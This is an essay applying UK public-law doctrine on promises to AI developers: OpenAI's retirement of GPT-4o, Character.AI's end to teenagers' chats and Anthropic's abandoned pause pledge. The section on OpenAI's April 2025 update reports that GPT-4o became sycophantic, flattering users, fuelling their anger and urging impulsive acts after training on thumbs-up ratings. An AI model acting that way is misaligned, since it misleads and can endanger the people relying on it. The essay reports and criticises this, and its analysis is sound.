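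The six-month rule is an imperfect guide to what "plenty" meant in August 2025, because the examples on OpenAI's page include models that did not yet exist. The company's practice at the time is better evidence. Of the retirements it announced to API developers during 2025, the shortest notice before shutdown was 87 days, for a coding model. That record is more consistent than the parliamentary convention in *EBA*, which ministers had often ignored. But API retirements affected businesses with software to rewrite, and most subscribers would not have known about OpenAI's record on them. OpenAI had no practice of giving long notice in ChatGPT.

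A court could find that 15 days' notice was too short to be "plenty" without deciding exactly how many days would be enough, even if OpenAI argued that a word with no agreed meaning cannot be "clear and unambiguous". It is hard to see 15 days as plenty except by comparison with the first time, when there was no notice.

Altman's promise of notice applied only to retirement, so it gave users no claim over being switched to another model mid-conversation. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could do this when a conversation was sensitive or emotional, even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Users complained about changes of this kind at least as often as about the arrangements for retirement. In Wu's study of #keep4o posts, 7.9 per cent were mainly about OpenAI's interventions in how the model behaved, and 6.7 per cent mainly about how it managed the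 transition.

### Who can commit the company

The Upper Tribunal held in HI's case that a presenting officer could bind the Home Secretary, but in *Reprotech* a planning officer's opinion could not bind the council. A developer may speak through its chief executive, a help page or its terms of service, and people could reasonably give these different weight.

A chief executive has more apparent authority than anyone else in a company. Few customers would think they had to check with the board before believing what Altman said about ChatGPT. The informality of a post or an interview affects the clarity of a statement more than its authority, because people speak loosely in those settings and listeners allow for it. Altman's post is fairly good evidence of a commitment because it announced a decision about the same model.

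More junior staff cannot usually commit the company in this way. According to Wu, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" wrote of GPT-4o on 6 November 2025, "I hope it dies soon". Nobody would treat that as official notice of the model's retirement. Similarly, Anthropic employees who called the pause rule binding could not make it stronger than its published text, but their remarks are evidence of how a reasonable reader would have understood that text.

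A help page may be the safest source to rely on, even though no famous name is attached to it. OpenAI publishes its notice periods in its official documentation for customers who need to plan. As with officials' letters in HI's case, the system would become unworkable if customers had to confirm each page with the legal department.

Terms of service are the most formal of the three, and a company may use them to reserve a broad right to change or withdraw its products. Such a clause would be a serious obstacle to a claim in contract law, but a court applying public law would read it together with the company's other statements. A company can reserve the right to withdraw a model and still promise plenty of notice first, so the clause would not necessarily cancel Altman's assurance. It would be a stronger defence against a claim that OpenAI had promised to keep GPT-4o indefinitely.

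### Who received the promise

Altman addressed paying ChatGPT users, a very large group, but one whose members can prove they belong to it. OpenAI's API customers are even easier to identify, since the company promises to email active users of a model before retiring it.

Anthropic made its pause pledge to the public, and the one partial exception concerns its distribution partners, the companies that help bring its models to customers. In 2023 Anthropic said that its contracts with these partners must bind them to the same or similar safety measures. More or less in return, it promised them continued access to their existing models during a pause. A partner that had accepted costly safety measures on this basis would satisfy even the narrow version of the doctrine from *United Policyholders*, which requires the claimant to have given or lost something. But such a partner already has a contract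 with Anthropic, so it needs the doctrine less than anyone else does.

### Relying on a model and relying on a promise

Thomas Martin, the older of the two farmers, is 74. He had relied on full tax relief and had set up no trust or other plan for his estate. But this was not reliance on the promise of consultation, and his lawyers conceded that the claimants could not show they had relied on that promise to their detriment. He argued that reliance was unnecessary.

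Most of the evidence about GPT-4o also does not show that users relied on Altman's assurance of plenty of notice. According to Wu, the model was available in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default for the first 451. Altman gave the assurance only after those 451 days, so the habits and attachments people formed in the first 15 months cannot be reliance on it. A claimant would have to point to something they did between August 2025 and the end of January 2026 because they expected that notice, such as renewing a subscription, starting a long project with the model or putting off a move to another one.

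OpenAI reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure measures what people did, so it avoids the problems of surveys. But it does not measure how much each user lost, and OpenAI had already made other models the default by then. A small number would not necessarily hurt a claimant. Miss Coughlan was one of eight patients, and the court counted that in her favour.

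Respondents to the campaigners' survey reported severe losses. According to the #Keep4o Community, 645 people responded, and 95 per cent of the users with health conditions or disabilities who had tried other models said that none could replace GPT-4o. But people who had switched happily had little reason to answer. The survey also cannot show how 15 days' notice affected users, because it began in December 2025 and its organisers published the results a week before OpenAI retired the model. The losses it records come from the first removal and from the switching between models.

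Academic researchers have mostly studied what people posted. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025. Two researchers read all of them and found that in about 13 per cent, users said they depended on the model for work or other practical tasks, and in about 27 per cent, they said they were emotionally attached to it. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Lai warns that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate, and that those who post may differ from those who do not. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recorded similar feelings among Japanese users, one of whom wrote of crying all morning.

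Wu covered a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. About 40 per cent of the posts that were clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping the model. Of these, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent alternative, and 11 per cent personalised support or a history of working together. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, for the main classification. The campaigners' case file describes the same number of posts from the same months but puts the lack of an equivalent at 18 per cent, so these shares depend a good deal on how the researcher defines the categories. None of the categories specifically identifies people who acted on Altman's assurance.

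*OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) reported that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save GPT-4o and that some users cancelled their subscriptions over GPT-4o's retirement. The cancellations suggest that those subscribers were paying for GPT-4o, but do not show that they had kept paying because they expected a long warning.

The most ambitious study, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), examined distress after companies altered or withdrew an AI companion. It identified 30 such events, including the GPT-4o removal. For 19 events with enough data, the researchers analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before to 14 days after. They used software to classify each one and compared the trends with those in forums on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per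 cent when the change began, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6 per cent. The estimated rise for suicidal language was 11.5 per cent, but the range of uncertainty included no change.

Do and colleagues found weaker evidence for the benefits of notice than campaigners might hope. The immediate response did not clearly differ between changes that companies had explained beforehand and those they had not, although language suggesting depression seemed to increase more over the following days when users had not been adequately warned. Practical help, such as letting users export conversations or temporarily keep the old version, made more difference. Without it, the initial jump in the odds of a post expressing loneliness was larger by a factor of about 1.5.

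The study cannot show whether 15 days was enough. The researchers classed communication only as adequate or inadequate, and they counted the companion app Soulmate's announcement, made about a week before it closed, as adequate. They also included most events only if users had visibly objected, which may make disruptions look more harmful than they usually are. They measured the language of whole forums rather than the health of individuals. An earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, which they cite, did find that a warning reduced people's sense of loss when an immersive AI interaction ended, particularly among the most attached.

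An assurance might also harm people by encouraging them to wait. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, found that users who thought the loss of a companion was reversible kept trying to get it back, while those who thought it final were more likely to look back on the relationship and accept its end. OpenAI had reversed the first removal within days, and Altman's later remarks may have led some users to think the model was safe from removal. If so, they lost time they could have used to prepare, which is close to what the law means by detrimental reliance. No study has tested this directly.

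Businesses could prove reliance more easily. OpenAI says its notice periods give customers time to evaluate replacements, test how their software behaves and complete the move, and so invites them to plan around those periods. A company that chose a generally available model over a preview version because of the longer notice planned in this way. That company's contracts, schedules and engineers' invoices could show what it would lose if OpenAI cut the period short.

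It is harder to say how large such losses usually are. Wu cites research on older industries, including a study by Chen and Hitt that found large differences in switching costs between online brokers, but there seem to be no comparable figures for moving software from one language model to another. OpenAI's own records show that customers can face these costs repeatedly. When OpenAI withdrew the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o from the API on 17 February 2026, it recommended a GPT-5.1 chat model instead. It shut that model down on 23 July, so a business that had followed the advice on the last possible day had to move again 156 days later. OpenAI gave about three months' notice each time, so it could keep its promise of notice while customers paid for two migrations in half a year.

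### Did anyone choose a product because of a safety framework?

There is much less evidence that users relied on the pause pledge. The studies of GPT-4o users concern a model people could talk to, and none examined whether people chose a developer for its safety policy. The 2023 policy also mainly concerned future models, so a customer who read all of it would have learned very little about the product they were buying, though a lot about the company.

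Reliance is best documented among employees, since even an Anthropic employee who defended the company agreed that the policy had helped with recruitment. Among customers, the most plausible claimant is a large organisation that compares suppliers formally. It could prove reliance in the ordinary way if its records showed that it had scored developers on their safety frameworks, chosen Anthropic because of the pause pledge, and turned down a cheaper offer. Such records may well exist, but no customer appears to have published any.

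Even this organisation would struggle to show a large loss, because Claude worked as well after Anthropic dropped the pledge as it had before. The organisation could claim the extra price it had paid, or the cost of switching if its own rules required a supplier with a firmer commitment, but by 2026 it would have had trouble finding such a supplier.

On Lord Kerr's view, the lack of reliance would not defeat a claim about the pledge. The amendment clause is a bigger obstacle, because even a claimant who could prove their full loss would have relied on a policy that Anthropic had openly said it would revise.

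## When safety or another public interest justifies breaking the promise

Proving that a developer made a clear promise would not be enough for a user to win, because a public body in the developer's position could still justify breaking it with a good enough reason. Developers sometimes have a serious reason. If a model turns out to be harming people, its maker should not have to keep supplying it merely because customers expected to have it until June. But a company can also present a commercial decision as a safety decision. In the dispute over Anthropic's pause pledge, the company and its critics both base their arguments on safety.

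### The test in *Nadarajah*

Under the test that Laws LJ proposed in *Nadarajah* in 2005, a public body may break a promise if it has a legal duty to do so, or if breaking it is "a proportionate response" to a legitimate aim that the body is pursuing in the public interest. The court is the judge, "or the last judge", of whether the response is proportionate, so a minister who sincerely thinks it is can still lose. Laws LJ did not need this test to decide the case, but courts have used it since, including the High Court in *EBA* in May 2026.

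Proportionality comes from human rights law, where judges usually ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a milder measure would have worked, and whether the benefit outweighs the harm to the person affected. A council that promised a family a particular house might want to give it to someone in greater need, which is a legitimate aim. But the council would struggle to show that its decision was proportionate if it could have given that person a similar empty house nearby.

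One of Laws LJ's "pointers" favours the government. A claimant would face "a steeper climb" if the government raised wide-ranging or "macro-political" issues.

He had used that last term in *Begbie*, where a girl lost state help with her private school fees when a new government abolished the scheme. In his view, a court should supervise a decision less closely the more it belongs to the macro-political field. Governments make such decisions on broad ideas of the public interest, and he thought these could more readily override the expectations that an earlier policy had given particular groups.

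### Why Mrs Finucane lost

The UK Supreme Court accepted the government's reasons for refusing Mrs Finucane a public inquiry, although ministers had unequivocally promised her one.

The Conservatives, the larger party in the coalition government that took office in May 2010, had campaigned against long and expensive inquiries into Northern Ireland's past. The Northern Ireland Secretary, Owen Paterson, told Parliament that he would weigh six factors, including the original commitment, public concern, delay and cost. Two days before ministers met to decide, the senior official Sir Jeremy Heywood asked in an email whether the Prime Minister seriously thought it right to "renege" on a clear commitment. He could not think of any argument for refusing a proper inquiry, though he later softened this view.

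On 11 July 2011, ministers decided against an inquiry. According to the minutes, David Cameron said that the main objective was to find the truth. He thought a quicker, independent review of the papers would do that better than a long, costly inquiry that national security might make unworkable. Sir Desmond de Silva, a former UN war crimes prosecutor, carried out the review. He saw many more documents than earlier investigators and found that state employees had "actively furthered and facilitated" the murder. However, he had no power to hold oral hearings.

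Lord Kerr held that a claimant will find it difficult to enforce a government promise that political issues have overtaken, provided that ministers decided to depart from it in good faith and on genuine policy grounds. He found that the ministers in this case had done so.

This is more lenient than the test in *Nadarajah*, although Lord Kerr quoted that case at length. On Mrs Finucane's account, Paterson had earlier identified a public inquiry with firm limits on time and cost as a viable option. A judge looking for the smallest departure from the promise would have asked why ministers rejected that option, but Lord Kerr did not. He called the decision one of "considerable political importance", on which the Prime Minister was entitled to exercise political judgment.

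### The Afghan scheme that closed without notice

*EBA* is the closest public law case to a developer's claim that it had no time to warn anyone. The claimant's solicitors were still gathering evidence when ministers closed the Afghan relocation scheme on 1 July 2025.

The scheme had far more applicants than officials could handle. By April 2025 Afghans had made about 185,000 applications, many of them duplicates. About 27,000 separate applicants said they had served in the "Triples", the Afghan units that worked with British special forces, but only 5,000 people had ever served in them. In February officials expected to need five years to review a backlog of some 20,000 cases, and about 1,250 applications were arriving each month. By late June the backlog exceeded 30,000. Officials had rejected 90 per cent of the applications they assessed in the six months to February, and the government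 later told Parliament that over 95 per cent of all applications were duplicates or ineligible.

Ministers had another reason, which they could not make public. In February 2022 the Ministry of Defence had accidentally released details of some 18,800 Afghan applicants and family members. A super-injunction prevented anyone from reporting the leak or the injunction itself. Officials thought the news would soon come out anyway and cause a huge rush of applications if the scheme was still open. They had seen a smaller rush in October 2024, when applications rose by 300 per cent after a minister made a statement about the Triples.

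Officials first recommended closing the scheme with 21 days' notice, and in March 2025 they thought that closing it without notice would be politically untenable. By late April, more people knew about the leak. Officials then gave ministers a choice between no notice, seven days and 21 days, and recommended giving no notice.

Males LJ found no promise of notice and no consistent practice of giving it, so the claimant had no legitimate expectation. He added that, even if there had been one, closing the scheme without notice was justified. He decided whether it was justified himself, rather than asking only whether ministers had been rational.

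Males LJ found that the government wanted to finish the existing cases so that the people in most danger could move to Britain. A last-minute rush of mostly ineligible applications would have delayed them. The scheme had been open for four years, ministers had said publicly that it would close, and applicants only had to fill in a short online form, so he thought most eligible people had probably applied already. The claimant's lawyers said this was mere administrative convenience. He replied that genuine applicants were in danger while they waited. The lawyers also argued that ministers could have given a few days' notice, since they did not expect the leak to become public before 7 July. He rejected this because the news could have come out at any time and any notice would have caused some kind of rush.

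The government's evidence was weakest on the people it would shut out. Officials believed that few eligible Afghans had yet to apply, but the government told Parliament that it had no data on how many might apply in future. Its past decisions also gave reason for doubt. In one period, it asked British special forces whether the applicants in 1,585 cases had served in the Triples, and it found none of them eligible. A later review of such refusals overturned 884. That number is small compared with 185,000 applications, so most applicants were probably still ineligible, but the reversals should make a court cautious about officials' estimates of how many eligible people remain.

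In *EBA*, notice itself would have caused the harm, and this is the feature of the case that matters most for developers. The same is true of some decisions about AI models, such as withdrawing one that people could rush to misuse. More often, notice only prolongs an existing risk by a few weeks, and the developer would have to show that the risk was too serious to prolong.

### OpenAI withdraws a flattering update

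No court could apply the test to a private company in this way today, but its questions can be applied to any decision to take away something people expected to keep. For example, if OpenAI had promised ChatGPT users reasonable notice before changing a model, the questions would help assess whether it could have justified the sudden change it made in April 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April that made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

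No law appears to have required OpenAI to roll back the GPT-4o update, so it would have to show that the rollback was proportionate. The rollback would pass that test easily. Its aim was legitimate because the updated model had been validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes the model as endorsing harmful statements. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so giving even a few days' notice would have exposed a great many of them to this behaviour. OpenAI also tried a milder measure first, and users kept GPT-4o, losing only a version that was a few days old.

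OpenAI was largely to blame for the emergency. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes helped to weaken the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because a small trial with users had gone well, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". These mistakes are good reasons to criticise the release, but they don't justify leaving a harmful update in place. In *EBA*, the court accepted that the Ministry of Defence had to act without warning, even though the Ministry had caused the leak itself.

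Within a week OpenAI had published a timeline, the probable causes and the tests it should have run. It gave no figures on how often the update had behaved badly, but users had seen the behaviour, so OpenAI's account was easier to check than most claims about a model's dangers. OpenAI also said it would "proactively communicate" about future changes to ChatGPT's models, even subtle ones. In another emergency, the urgency would excuse announcing a change late, but OpenAI would still have to announce it.

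### Character.AI ends teenagers' open-ended chats

Character.AI let people talk with AI characters, and many teenagers became attached to theirs. After several lawsuits accused it of endangering children (Fortune, 2025), the company announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit these users to two hours a day at first and then to less. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the app would lose about a tenth of its 20 million users because of the change.

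If Character.AI had promised these teenagers continued access, it could not have justified breaking the promise by citing a legal duty, since pressure from lawsuits and regulators is not yet a duty. But protecting children is plainly a legitimate aim. The company could also explain why it did not simply improve its filters. It said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

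How well the restriction would work is less clear. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the company's planned age checks. If many teenagers could get around them, the ban would protect fewer people, while those who obeyed it would still lose their chats.

The length of notice was also a safety question. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, the bioethics professor Jodi Halpern welcomed the ban but warned that children might be at risk of self-harm or suicide if they lost a companion too abruptly. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's technology, thought time limits were better than a sudden stop but wanted a more gradual withdrawal. He also said the company should do more to connect distressed children with clinicians. A Character.AI spokesperson replied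 that the company had consulted experts in teenagers' online safety, announced the change widely and given users lists of mental health resources.

In *EBA*, ministers shut out some people to protect others who were already in the queue. Character.AI's ban was meant to protect the same teenagers who might suffer from losing the chats. The danger of the chats alone therefore could not have justified an overnight ban, but the company also could not have let them run for another year while saying that they might be harmful. A reduced service for 27 days was a defensible compromise, but none of the company's quoted statements explains why it chose that period. Torney's criticism is stronger because Do and colleagues found that practical help during such changes mattered more than advance warning.

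### Why OpenAI retired GPT-4o

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that few people still chose the model and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. It did not say that GPT-4o was dangerous. OpenAI also said that it had used feedback from people who liked GPT-4o to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now adjust qualities such as warmth.

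Other people have suggested safety reasons for retiring GPT-4o. Besides the OpenAI researcher's remark that the model was "insufficiently aligned", critics could cite the sycophantic update or the lawsuits by state attorneys general. But OpenAI had already replaced that update with what it called a more balanced version, and the states sued only after the retirement.

These reasons might have justified retiring GPT-4o if OpenAI had relied on them. But under *Paponette*, a public body must itself identify the interest that it says justifies breaking a promise. Courts are wary of reasons that appear only after the event, because a defence devised later can make almost any decision look better.

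OpenAI also did not act as though it saw an urgent danger. It gave subscribers 15 days' warning and left API access unchanged at the time. In the same announcement, it promised to reduce "overly cautious or preachy responses" and spoke of "treating adults like adults". OpenAI may have worried about a slower harm, such as emotional dependence, but that would be a reason for a gradual withdrawal, as it was at Character.AI.

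Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice", so OpenAI would have to justify the short notice, not the retirement itself. On the evidence it published, the notice period fails the test. Better replacements and a wish to concentrate on newer models explain why OpenAI had to retire GPT-4o eventually, but not why it had to do so in February. Keeping the model until the end of April would have given subscribers three months' notice. The low usage shows that relatively few people stood to lose the model, but it also suggests that serving them for longer would not have taken much computing power. OpenAI might still have needed staff and machines to maintain an old model, but it published no estimate of the cost.

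### Could pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic defended abandoning its unilateral pause pledge on public safety grounds. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it argues that the danger to society depends on everyone's models, not only its own. If it paused to improve its safeguards while others kept releasing poorly protected models, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would fall behind and could no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. The public might then be in more danger than if the company had broken its promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

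Preventing a catastrophe is as legitimate an aim as any public body could have. The dispute is about whether dropping the pledge helps to achieve it. Anthropic's argument works only if its rivals would keep developing AI even if it paused, if they would be less careful, and if staying at the frontier would let it prevent more harm than its own risky models might cause. These assumptions could be true, but the company admits that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". In *EBA*, ministers also acted on a prediction, but they could point to an earlier jump in applications. Anthropic gave no example of a developer that had paused alone and made matters worse.

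Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real. But they think a pause would have been a credible signal that the company considered the risks serious, and that it could have prompted others to tackle the problem together. A published report admitting to an unacceptable risk would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. They also argue that if only strong regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

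Anthropic says that governments have acted slowly and now care more about competitiveness and growth. But I.M.J. McInnis, in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz, argues that developers help to create political will and should tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that people need to be able to rely on commitments when circumstances are unfavourable, "not just when they're easy to make".

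Some people outside the company took its side. The AI researcher known as davidad wrote that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that racing was now the right choice for both safety and profit. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, agreed with part of this and said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026.

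Even if Anthropic is right about the danger of pausing alone, it may have had the milder option of keeping the competitor exception in version 2.2 and lowering its safeguards only if a less careful rival reached a dangerous threshold. Williams and Freund reply that this would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. They prefer an honest change of policy to a promise that the company would not have kept.

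That is a good reason for being open about the change, but Anthropic also reversed its starting point. Under the old policy, it would start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were lax. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund explain, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It could have kept the strict starting point and required published evidence about rivals before using the exception. Anthropic says it considered keeping the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It was right to reject that option, but its reason does not rule out a stricter exception.

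The pause Anthropic began on 30 November 2026 covers only releases. A company that delays a release can keep training and studying models, so Anthropic's argument about losing the ability to do safety research applies much more strongly to a pause in training. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause, but it is too early to say whether this will be one.

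### Is competitive pressure a public interest?

A developer that falls behind its rivals may lose customers, staff and investors, but these are private losses. In *Coughlan*, even the health authority's wish to save public money did not release it from its promise, so a company could hardly justify breaking a promise to protect its own revenue.

Anthropic claims that its falling behind would also harm everyone else. This is a public reason, but it supports what the company would want to do for commercial reasons, so outsiders learn little about its motives from the fact that it kept training. They would have more reason to believe the argument if the company also acted on it against its commercial interests, for example by supporting laws that would slow it down along with its rivals.

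Every developer can also make the same argument about its competitors. If each treats the others' progress as a reason to continue, none will ever pause, however dangerous their models become. Mowshowitz fears that the argument will become "a basically universal excuse" for going ahead. Anthropic already had serious competitors when it made its pledge in 2023, so the pledge would have meant very little if their existence alone could release the company from it.

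It therefore matters whether anything had changed by 2026. In HI's case, the Upper Tribunal did not let the Home Office reverse its decision just because a later official took a different view of the same evidence. Anthropic already faced competition in 2023, when it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. But it had hoped that governments would be helping to organise safeguards by the time it reached the higher safety levels. They were not, which was a real change, though Anthropic could have foreseen it.

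Competitive pressure should count as a public interest only if the developer can show how a particular delay would endanger the public. For instance, it might have evidence that a rival with poor security was about to release a similarly capable model, and that pausing would stop the developer's own researchers from completing a defence against that model's misuse. The fact that other companies are building AI would not be enough.

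### Who judges the developer's reasons?

Whether to slow down AI development is a highly macro-political question, so a court reviewing a minister's decision on it would probably intervene very little. Males LJ left the moral question in *EBA* to ministers because they are "democratically accountable", which Anthropic's executives are not. The breadth of the issue is therefore no reason for outsiders to trust the company's judgment, although it explains why a judge might be reluctant to replace that judgment with their own.

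Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on a "marginal risk analysis", an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. If the company finds that the industry as a whole is creating a high risk and relies partly on such an argument, its Risk Report has to cover four topics:

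- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its decision;
- what benefits it expects from continuing;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is the closest the policy comes to the justification that *Nadarajah* requires. But Anthropic itself decides whether the overall risk is high and how much it has relied on the argument. Williams and Freund call this kind of arrangement "grading its own homework".

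An outside reviewer could be a better judge. Anthropic requires its reviewers to have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with people there. They see almost everything in the report, comment on its reasoning and may publish their criticisms. However, the company sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks for their comments within 30 days, so the board may already have made up its mind. Reviewers also cannot stop a release or restore an old promise.

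Outsiders also cannot demand the company's internal papers, as judges can. Heywood's objection came to light in *Finucane*, and in *EBA* the court read advice that most members of Parliament had never seen. Anthropic shares staff feedback on a Risk Report with the board and the Trust but does not promise to publish it. If the company's own experts objected to a decision as strongly as Heywood did, the public might never know.

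The documents in *EBA* show roughly what a developer should publish if it wants others to accept that safety required it to abandon a pause.

| Question | Evidence before the court in *EBA* | Equivalent from a developer |
|---|---|---|
| How serious is the problem? | The size of the backlog and the danger to people waiting | The model's test results and the safeguards it lacks |
| Would keeping the promise make it worse? | The 300 per cent rise in applications after an earlier announcement | How soon rivals will have a similar model, and how well they will protect it |
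| Would a milder step have worked? | Advice comparing no notice, seven days and 21 days | A comparison with a shorter pause, or a pause on release alone |
| Who loses, and how much? | An admission that some eligible people could no longer apply | An estimate of the extra risk to the public if work continues |
| Who decided, and when? | Dated advice and ministers' decisions | The date, who approved the decision, and any serious internal objections |

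A developer could not safely publish all of this, because detailed tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone build one. Ministers in *EBA* similarly could not tell Parliament about the leak, but the court later examined the full papers and published its conclusions. An outside evaluator could do much the same for a developer. METR's November 2026 review of part of Anthropic's Risk Report shows that such a check can produce real disagreement.

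In an emergency such as the April 2025 rollback, a developer has to act first and publish its evidence later. Anthropic faced no such emergency when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its staff had been discussing such a change for over a year, so the company had time to publish its evidence and hear objections before the board voted.
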